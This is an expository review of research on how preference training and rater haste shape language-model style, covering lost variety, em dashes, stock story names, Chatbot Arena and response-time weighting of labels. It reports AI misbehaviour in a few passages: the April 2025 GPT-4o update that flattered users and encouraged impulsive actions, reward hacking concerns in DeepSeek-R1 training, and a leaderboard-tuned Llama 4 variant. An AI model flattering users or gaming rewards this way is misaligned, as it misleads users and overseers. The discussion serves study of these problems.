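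Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. These kept 93% of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce variety much.

A different measure also shows OLMo 2 losing variety at every stage. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten answers to each of 300 prompts and used a separate base model to measure how hard each answer was to predict from the ones before it. If the tenth answer is still hard to predict from the first nine, the set is varied. They multiplied this difficulty by a score for how plausible the answers were individually, so that gibberish wouldn't count as variety.

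Earlier researchers attributed more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark. The paper also cites Kirk and colleagues, who found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Part of Kirk's work used human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon's team, so training on human labels can reduce variety too.

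The OLMo results provide little evidence about human raters, because the developers built their preference data largely from AI judgments. OLMo 2 follows the recipe of Tülu 3, in which GPT-4o rated the comparisons. Much of Olmo 3's data pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, and the data for Olmo 3 Instruct also includes pairs judged by GPT models. DPO can evidently reduce variety even when the preference data doesn't come from raters under time pressure.

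Some of the loss of variety was desirable, since a base model's answers differ partly because many are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

The trade-off between variety and preference is sharpest in fiction. Olmo 3's stories lost about 63% of their variety in meaning, yet an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. The models that skipped fine-tuning and DPO kept all of their variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Variety in wording rose even as variety in meaning fell, with Think's stories going from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale of lexical variety. A reader who saw only one story could easily mistake its rich vocabulary for originality.

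### Formatting, em dashes and "not X but Y"

Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* shows how a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model explained RLHF before and after preference training. The first answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second is nearly twice as long and has three lists with bold labels, even though the training included a correction for length. Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people "evaluating them quickly", but in Tülu's case GPT-4o supplied the judgments.

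The earlier answer also contains a "not X but Y" sentence, in which agents are "guided not by handcrafted reward functions but by the nuanced understanding" of their trainers. The later answer has no sentence of exactly that form. One pair of answers can't establish a trend, but the model could clearly write this construction before any preference training.

A rater who sees a stylistic device in one answer may find it crisp. The reward model also scores one answer at a time, so neither accounts for the same device appearing in hundreds of other answers. Giving raters more time per comparison wouldn't help, because people can notice the repetition only when they read many answers, as regular users do.

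In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays that 12 models wrote on everyday topics. Most models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words under each set of instructions. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one had a higher rate than any of the models.

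Freeburg traces language models' frequent use of em dashes to Markdown, the plain-text markup that websites use for headings and lists. On this account, models learn from web text to mark boundaries with dashes, and raters who like orderly prose then reward the result. When asked for plain paragraphs without Markdown, GPT-4.1 dropped its headings and bullet points but still used 9.1 em dashes per thousand words, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to 0.2.

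The experiment can't show that raters caused these rates, because the companies differ in their data, fine-tuning and much else. Freeburg compared only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its trained version. The base version wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words and the Instruct version wrote none, but four are too few to show whether training raises or lowers the rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used only 1.4 em dashes per thousand words, which suggests that a developer can largely remove them from one model to the next.

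In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suggests that the habit comes from pretraining text instead. GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, which hardly used them. Goedecke suspects that OpenAI began scanning printed books between the two models, as court filings show Anthropic did from February 2024. Many of those books may have been old, and dashes were most common in English around 1860, at about 0.35% of words, compared with 0.25 to 0.275% recently.

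These figures support a smaller effect than the one Goedecke tries to explain. Even training data made up entirely of prose from 1860 would contain only 30 to 40% more dashes than modern prose, far short of a tenfold increase. An article from McGill University gives a rate of about 1.6 dashes per thousand words in OpenWebText, a collection that resembles pretraining data. GPT-4.1's rate was more than six times that. Models probably learned to use dashes in pretraining, and something later made them use dashes much more often.

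Approval may explain the em dashes. Goedecke mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had added them because people liked them. This is the most direct link between approval and the punctuation, but it doesn't establish whether those people were raters or users, or how long they spent reading. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to ignore custom instructions to avoid em dashes, and Altman later announced that it would follow them.

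### Showy fiction

The best-known argument that quick judgment shapes style is about fiction. In the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized stories by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The stories were full of what nostalgebraist called eyeball kicks, flashy phrases that grab a reader's attention immediately. In one example, from either R1 or an experimental OpenAI model, a woman finds her shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke".

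In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander builds a theory of taste on nostalgebraist's essay. He argues that a model with limited ability, under strong pressure to please, learns a few easy tricks that work on untrained readers. It can memorize 20 or 30 literary-sounding words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and join something concrete to something abstract. The result impresses readers for half a second, until they notice that it means nothing. Alexander thinks that people with little training probably rated the styles R1 tried out, and that the model adjusted toward whatever they liked.

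As a parallel, Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer who says that ChatGPT writes like people who went through Kenya's schools. The national primary-school exam gave pupils forty minutes to write an English composition, and teachers trained them to open with a proverb and use impressive vocabulary. Alexander thinks their writing resembled AI prose because pupils with limited English were writing under pressure for graders with limited English.

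The theory fits the earlier example of the polished wrong answer, but it combines three causes: raters' haste, their lack of training, and their limited exposure to a model's writing. An inexperienced reader may still admire a hollow simile after an hour, even if an editor would see through it in seconds. Alexander concedes that some of R1's lines make sense and become annoying only through repetition, which a rater wouldn't notice by spending more time on a single story. The essay includes no experiment to separate the three causes.

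### Who judged DeepSeek-R1's answers

The guess about human raters looks wrong for the helpfulness labels used in training DeepSeek's R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers used another of their models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers assigned at random. The developers averaged the four scores, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that winning and losing answers had similar lengths across the dataset. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 such pairs and used it to supply rewards for questions that included creative writing.

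People contributed in other ways. Annotators rewrote some of R1's early reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model imitated their versions to produce more examples, which annotators then checked. For writing and other tasks without checkable answers, the developers reused part of V3's supervised data. V3's creative-writing examples came from an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, and people checked them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with repeated votes to make its judgments more reliable.

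R1's developers used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Over that stage, R1's score on the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The developers didn't track imagery in fiction, so the eyeball kicks could have come from this stage, from the supervised examples or from pretraining.

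R1 therefore weakens the claim that hurried people taught models to write this way, because it became a prime example of the style even though a model judged its helpfulness. A revised version of Alexander's theory could still be true. V3 may reward the same superficial tricks, either because it judges literary quality poorly or because it absorbed people's first impressions from text and earlier training. Human haste would then be a remote influence at most, and no published evidence links V3's preferences to hurried raters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the experimental fiction model.

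### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Language models reuse stock characters in their stories, and researchers can try to trace this habit to the training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, with no other guidance. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in just over half.

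"Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels, so published fiction doesn't explain why the models use it so often. It was also rare in Olmo 3's public pretraining data. The highest rate in any of the human or training texts was 52.7 per million, in the stories used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 such stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words.

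| Training stage of Olmo 3 | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Most of the stories with these words come from supervised data, so the model could have learned the pattern by imitation. But if it had only copied the frequencies in its data, about one story in 26 would contain one of the words. The higher shares in the later stages suggest that preference and reinforcement training strengthened the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steered models away from the many stories with copyrighted characters or adult content and left these safe ones as the default.

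Under the formula for ideal training, a moderate preference could be enough to move a trait from 3.9% of answers to 88.3%. That change multiplies the trait's odds by nearly 190. At an optimization strength of 10, it requires a reward gap of 0.52, which corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons. This is only an illustration, because the 88.3% combines four models and the training stories answered many kinds of requests.

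The counts can't establish that such a preference existed, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story in each DPO pair. If rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the labels would not train the model to use the name more. Nobody has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories, which would directly test whether they matter.

Raters probably don't care much about the name Elias. But they may have liked gentle, self-contained stories, and the name would then have become more likely along with the rest of the text, as "crucial" did in the answer about bridges. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar concentration of names in nearly 45,000 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the usual names mostly made other names common, much as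 ruling out 42 produced 37.

### Raters' backgrounds and borrowed style

Raters who share a dialect may favor its vocabulary however long they spend on each label. Goedecke accepts this explanation for "delve", which he describes as more common in African English, and notes that OpenAI hired raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria. He rejects it for em dashes because a set of Nigerian English texts had only 0.022 per 100 words, less than a tenth of the general rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections and punctuation varies with the type of text.

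The account of Kenyan schooling gives a reason why raters from one region might admire formal vocabulary, but it is one writer's testimony about how people learn to write, with no data on how they judge model answers. Freeburg instead assumes that raters are disproportionately technical workers who like structured prose, and also gives no data. Juzek and Ward mention raters' age only as a possible explanation and don't test it.

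Developers also train models on text written by other models. Olmo 3 Think's supervised examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 Instruct's sources included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Goedecke points out that even developers who don't seek out AI-written text can hardly keep it out of web data.

Borrowing of this kind could explain why models from different companies have the same mannerisms. But training on AI-generated data doesn't explain where a mannerism began, so it is only a partial alternative to the theory about raters. If raters on one company's project favored a phrase, other developers' models could pick it up from that company's model, even if those developers never hired a rater. The phrase could equally have started in pretraining and spread the same way.

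### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users also judge answers, usually faster than paid raters and with no training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that users complained the chatbot was sucking up to them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

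In early May, OpenAI wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

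A simple sum shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' clicks. If flattering answers score 0.3 lower than candid ones on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the clicks, they have the higher total as soon as $w$ exceeds 0.6. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't disclose the real weights. It also named other possible contributors, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data, so the buttons may not have been decisive.

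OpenAI's tests before release failed to stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had used the model at length and knew what to look for, felt that its behavior was slightly off, which had not shown up in the quicker checks. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

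A user who clicks thumbs-up has no quota and earns nothing by rating quickly. Users also respond to flattery differently than paid raters do, because it praises their own ideas. A rater judging a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery and is often instructed to penalize it. Most users never click, so the feedback comes from those who react strongly enough to bother. The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can conflict with what users want over days or weeks, but it isn't evidence about how time pressure affects paid raters.

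### Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena don't know which two models they are comparing when they vote. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn their votes into a ranking. Visitors choose their own questions, so they may know the subject better than a paid rater would. They receive no instructions or pay, and they face no penalty for voting carelessly.

Length alone predicts these votes to some degree. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested reward models on votes from the site. On easy prompts, a baseline that considered only length agreed with 57.1% of the human choices, while a reward model with 340 billion parameters agreed with 61.9%. But visitors don't always prefer longer answers. Lambert attributes the high Arena scores of the Llama 3 Instruct models to a more entertaining personality, with shorter and cleverer answers than their rivals gave.

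In August 2024, the site's operators introduced style control, a statistical correction for visible features. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the usual formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\cdot(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, and $x$ lists an answer's length and how many headers, lists and bold passages it contains. The weight of each feature is $\gamma$, which the operators estimated from the votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.25 of that. The corrected log-odds is 0.16, equivalent to winning 54% of the votes.

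Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction, small models with long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. However, the correction removes credit for length even where a longer answer is more useful, and the original version didn't account for features such as flattery, emojis and a confident tone. It also can't make up for fact-checking that a visitor skipped.

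In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place in the site's voting. That version, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, was not the one the public could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. They published a large sample of the votes and added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

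Meta never described exactly how the two versions differed, so the drop in rank can't be attributed to style alone. The case also involves an incentive absent from ordinary rating, where the rater's employer wants labels that lead to a better product. Visitors usually don't have to keep using the model they vote for, so a company competing for a leaderboard position can benefit from features that win votes but would annoy a regular user.

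### What observation alone cannot separate

No two released models are known to differ only in how much time their raters had. Comparing the training stages of one model leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in style, but each new stage uses different prompts, example answers and judges as well as a different algorithm. If bold text becomes more common after DPO, the judges may have preferred it, the reward signal may have exaggerated a slight preference in the labels, or the preferred answers may have come from a model that already used more of it.

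A finished text doesn't show how long a rater took to choose it, and comparing models from different companies doesn't solve this problem. The models would grow alike if hurried raters everywhere liked the same surface features, but also if unhurried raters shared those tastes, or if the companies trained on similar books and on each other's output. Even a confirmed human preference for em dashes or vivid similes wouldn't show whether people hold that preference on reflection.

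## What happens when the labels or the raters are changed

If haste distorts preference labels, giving raters more time or better help should change the labels, and training on the new labels should change the model. Without a direct comparison of hurried and unhurried labels, the closest tests are studies that changed how much each label counts, what raters record, what help they get or how the reward model uses their choices, and studies that replaced the raters altogether.

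### Response time as a measure of preference

When raters almost all choose the same answer, their choices alone reveal little about how strong the preference is. In the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 2, a rater chooses the better answer 99.97% of the time when the drift is 2 and practically always when it is 4. It would take many thousands of labels to tell the two cases apart from choices alone. But the average decision takes 1.0 time units when the drift is 2 and 0.5 when it is 4.

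*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses this difference. Dividing the model's formula for the average choice by its formula for the average time gives

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{E[c]}{E[t]}$$

where $v$ is the drift, $a$ is the boundary, $t$ is the decision time, and $c$ is 1 if the rater chooses the first option and −1 otherwise. The ratio is 1 for the pair with a drift of 2 and 2 for the pair with a drift of 4. The researchers fitted the model to people in three datasets of choices and response times, then simulated more choices by those people. An algorithm that used times as well as choices was better at finding each person's favorite option. The simulated people followed the model exactly, though, so they never skimmed.

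Preference datasets usually contain each pair only once or a few times, which leaves no reliable average time for a pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore estimate the expected time $\hat t(x)$ with a separate model and minimize

$$L(r) = E\Big[\big(c - (t-\hat t(x))\,\hat r(x) - r(x)\,\hat t(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r(x)$ is the difference in reward between the two answers in pair $x$, and $\hat r(x)$ is a rough first estimate of it. The middle term adjusts for decisions that took more or less time than expected, so small errors in $\hat r$ and $\hat t$ barely affect the result. For a single pair that people compare many times, Sawarni and colleagues' formulas imply that response times reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1.8 if people choose the better option 88% of the time, and by a factor of nearly 190 if they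 choose it 99.97% of the time. They tested the method on a collection of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers raters who disagree. If nine raters in ten slightly prefer answer A (a drift of 0.2) and the tenth strongly prefers answer B (a drift of 3), the average preference favors B by 0.12. But with a boundary of 1, A wins 54% of the choices, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first. The difference in strength shows up in the response times, which average 0.33 time units for the rater who prefers B and 0.99 for the others.

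Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the results. They prove that this recovers the average preference even if every rater is anonymous and gives only one label. On real choices by 98 people between money now and money later, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the same direction. An estimate from choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement.

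### When a fast choice comes from skimming

A low boundary also makes choices fast, and the formulas don't separate this effect from that of a strong preference. With a drift of 0.5, a rater with a boundary of 2 takes 3.05 time units on average, and $E[c]/E[t]$ is 0.25. A hurried rater with a boundary of 1 takes 0.92 units on average, and the ratio is 0.5. The same preference therefore looks twice as strong in the hurried rater, who chooses the better answer less often. Under a Bradley-Terry model, which ignores time, it would look half as strong.

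Random clicking does limited damage because the choices average out to nearly zero, but a consistent shortcut is worse. Someone who always picks the longer answer after a glance makes uniform choices very quickly, and the formula converts these into a strong preference for length. In the example with A and B, the formula would give the same result whether a tenth of raters clicked on B for its layout or because they cared deeply about its content.

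Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one boundary, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses. They prove that if boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the group, so a few raters who skim could determine the estimate for everyone. They propose estimating separate boundaries for known groups, such as raters using different interfaces, but this doesn't help if careful and hurried people work under the same conditions.

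Reading time complicates this further because it depends on answer length. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to a fixed reading time and suggest treating the effect of length as part of the drift.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They use only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. Let $s_j$ be the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers in the $j$th-fastest of $k$ comparisons. Training maximizes the probability of the observed order:

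$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

The method pushes each chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's, and pushes hardest for the fastest choices. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model.

Ranking comparisons by response time worked poorly on real judgments of text. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. Ranking the comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed improved the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

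The researchers suspect that response times were uninformative because raters also had to record reasons and other ratings. Skimming could also have made the times uninformative, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Agreement between raters can also be misleading if they make the same mistake.

How strongly raters say they prefer an answer may still be useful for discarding weak labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed so many of their "slightly better" choices that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

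*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers flag unusually fast labels for review, which is nearly the opposite of giving them extra weight. It also suggests giving raters realistic time expectations, an "unsure" option and pay that doesn't penalize deliberation.

Reading traces could help decide which treatment is right, because they show whether a rater opened both answers before choosing. But a rater can pay attention to a claim without checking it. In an example from de Langis and colleagues, a rater focused on a claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the answer that contained it.

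### Marking parts of an answer

A plain comparison of two answers doesn't record what the rater liked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, four people highlighted passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, ticked reasons from a list of 39, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 seconds more than just choosing the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer.

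Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, in order. Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version as the winner. One annotated pair of answers could supply about ten preference pairs instead of one, although the researchers caution that pairs of different kinds may not be equally useful.

This method also narrows what each label rewards, mainly to the edit itself, because the two versions are otherwise the same.

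The researchers trained versions of the model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results on 40 new prompts.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version against the next | 1634 |

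A gap of 169 points on the usual Elo scale means the model trained on step-by-step edits would beat the one trained on plain choices about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates of 51% to 81%. The improvement from the intermediate steps over full rewrites alone wasn't statistically significant.

The span-trained models were also fine-tuned on the finished rewrites, but a model with only that fine-tuning scored 1377, so it alone can't explain the gain. The training algorithms also differed. The step-by-step pairs used a DPO variant designed for very similar answers, because standard DPO sometimes failed on them.

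These raters spent about seven minutes on each pair and had no reported deadline. Under a three-minute limit, an extra 36 seconds would take a fifth of the time. Highlighting may slow down raters who skim, but people can mark only the problems they notice, and raters who judged the same items almost never marked the same passages. The experiment tested one small model with feedback on 277 answers, and the researchers didn't measure whether its factual accuracy improved. The results support asking raters for more detail, but they don't show that more detail makes up for a lack of time.

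### Evidence, verdicts and debates

Search tools can shorten fact-checking, the part of rating most affected by a deadline. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to check single sentences from Gemini's answers, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1%.

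The researchers focused on the 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence. The AI was 60.5% accurate on these, and unassisted people were 69.3% accurate. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work. Seeing search results with quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement over no help.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence was worse than showing them the evidence alone, because they trusted the AI too much. They were right 84 to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and didn't lower it on the others.

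Debate didn't help either. Raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, and neither side could reply to the other. These raters relied less on the AI when it was wrong than raters who saw a single verdict, but they also gained nothing when it was right, and their overall accuracy was lower than with evidence alone. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier work, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. They also cite an AI critic, CriticGPT, that outperformed individual people, although people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

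In a later wave of the experiment, when the raters had more experience, those working without assistance correctly judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Even showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the pace also slowed, from 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave (2.4 minutes each) to an average of 13.0 in the later wave (4.6 minutes each). Longer checks may explain part of the gain. The evidence is weak because raters chose their own pace and the later figure combines people with and without help. A direct test would assign raters both the time per sentence and the type of help.

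In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter. Citations can shorten the search for a passage in a file, but an assistant may help less when raters have to judge whether an explanation is clear.

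In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants who were given AI suggestions while marking essays wrote fuller feedback in about the same time. They easily corrected the AI when it wrongly reported that something was missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly reported that a requirement was met. An AI that flags too many problems may therefore be safer for a hurried rater than one that overlooks them, provided the rater has time to check what it flags.

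### Corrections to the reward

A developer can also keep the labels and subtract a surface feature's contribution from the reward. In the invented example of a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one, polish was worth 1 point. Subtracting that point from the three-minute labels would change the wrong answer's net advantage from +0.22 to −0.78, so training would favor the correct answer. Raters who had found the error every time would have put the gap at 3 points, and the correction can't make up that difference because it doesn't replace the checks that raters skipped.

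Nobody knows exactly how much credit a feature deserves. The length corrections that Singhal and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues tried were unreliable or had side effects. A correction in training would also miss any feature its designers hadn't listed, as style control for Chatbot Arena does.

For agreement with a user's mistake, the theory of ideal training gives the size of the penalty. If training subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer, it multiplies their weights by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement then stays exactly as common as in the base policy when

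$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers before the penalty. If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.3 at any optimization strength. When rewards vary within each group, the required penalty can change with $\beta$.

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived has two limits. It lowers the reward for all agreeing answers equally, so a persuasive mistake keeps its advantage over a clumsy one. It also requires someone to know when the user is wrong, since a penalty on all agreement would punish a model for confirming the truth. Raters who had no time to check the facts can't provide that information.

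Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of individual labels that look biased. They add a number $q$, the assumed rationality of the choice, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(q\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad q = \sigma\big(k(h-D)\big)$$

An AI judge estimates $D$, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The constant $h$ sets the value of $D$ at which $q$ falls, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls.

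Lowering $q$ equally for all labels has no effect, because the reward model can stretch its scores to compensate. Only differences in $q$ between labels change the result. If three labels favor a biased answer and one favors the correct answer, the fitted reward ranks the correct answer first only when its label's $q$ is more than three times that of each of the others.

Horter and colleagues simulated raters who favored biased answers to different degrees, then trained Mistral 7B with the resulting reward models. They used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with a biased answer and a better one. Before this training, the model chose the better answer 42.4% of the time.

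| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Better answer chosen, fixed $q$ | Better answer chosen, adjusted $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results depended on how accurately the AI judge detected each bias. The improvement exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing. The researchers had also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct judges whose verdicts were reversed.

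These labels didn't come from real raters, and a textbook bias is easier to recognize than a false number in a fluent paragraph. To discount a label from a rater who missed such a number, the AI judge would have to find the error itself, and a judge that could do this reliably could label the pair directly. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI risks being paternalistic when it decides that people's stated preferences aren't their real ones.

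An earlier method by Shivam Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan comes closer to correcting for haste. It adjusts how rational raters are assumed to be, using signs of how difficult a comparison was, including the time spent on it. The evaluation examined the reward model, for example its sensitivity to facts and length, but not whether the method reduced cognitive bias.

### AI judges

In the comparison by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 favored long answers and bold text more strongly than Chatbot Arena's visitors did. AI judges don't work under a rater's deadline, so surface bias can evidently arise without one. However, AI judges aren't independent of people, because models can absorb human biases in training, as Horter and colleagues point out.

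In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), AI judges also penalized quantity less than people did. People and ten language models scored creative proposals from teams that had AI help at different stages of their work. Human raters lowered a submission's score by 0.179 points for each additional proposal it contained, while the models lowered it by 0.063. Training on the models' scores would therefore put less pressure on a system to leave out weak ideas.

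The people and the models agreed that AI help improved the work, and their team scores correlated at 0.61. But the timing of the help made a difference of 0.59 standard deviations in the human ratings and had no such effect in the models' ratings. Raters can therefore agree closely overall and still differ consistently on a particular quality.

More recent judges still change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, tested six models on nine known biases, for example by swapping the order of the answers, changing an answer's length, or telling the judge that 90% of people preferred one of the two. A robust judge would keep its verdict in most of these tests, but change it when the researchers inserted faulty reasoning into the better answer. The judges responded correctly in 74 to 88% of cases on average.

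Bias doesn't explain all of those failures, because the judges also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical questions. When Casu and colleagues asked the same question twice, the judges repeated their verdicts 81 to 97% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent, reversed 116 of 438 verdicts when questions from the answer-order test were repeated.

The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When a judge and a human rater both picked a winner, they chose the same answer 69 to 75% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance and includes ties, the best judge scored 0.32, and individual people scored 0.30 to 0.41.

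### Automatic checks

A confident tone doesn't affect the score from a program that runs code or compares a number with a known solution. But the program can still test too little, like the two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used, so replacing the rater solves the problem only if the program checks for what the developer wants.

Factual claims fall between what a program can verify and what only a person can judge. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker produced 50 verdicts per sentence, and they used the share that agreed as its confidence. When they accepted its confident verdicts and gave people only the 280 uncertain sentences (15% of the total), along with evidence, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A developer who kept the same number of paid hours could give raters almost seven times as long on each of those sentences as they would have if they judged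 every sentence. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, and the AI's confident mistakes would still go uncorrected.

These gains were measurable because careful raters had already established which sentences were accurate. No such answer key exists for humor, tone or the usefulness of an explanation. A developer can check how often an AI judge agrees with people about these qualities, but if those people chose in a hurry, high agreement may only mean that the judge reproduces their hurried choices.
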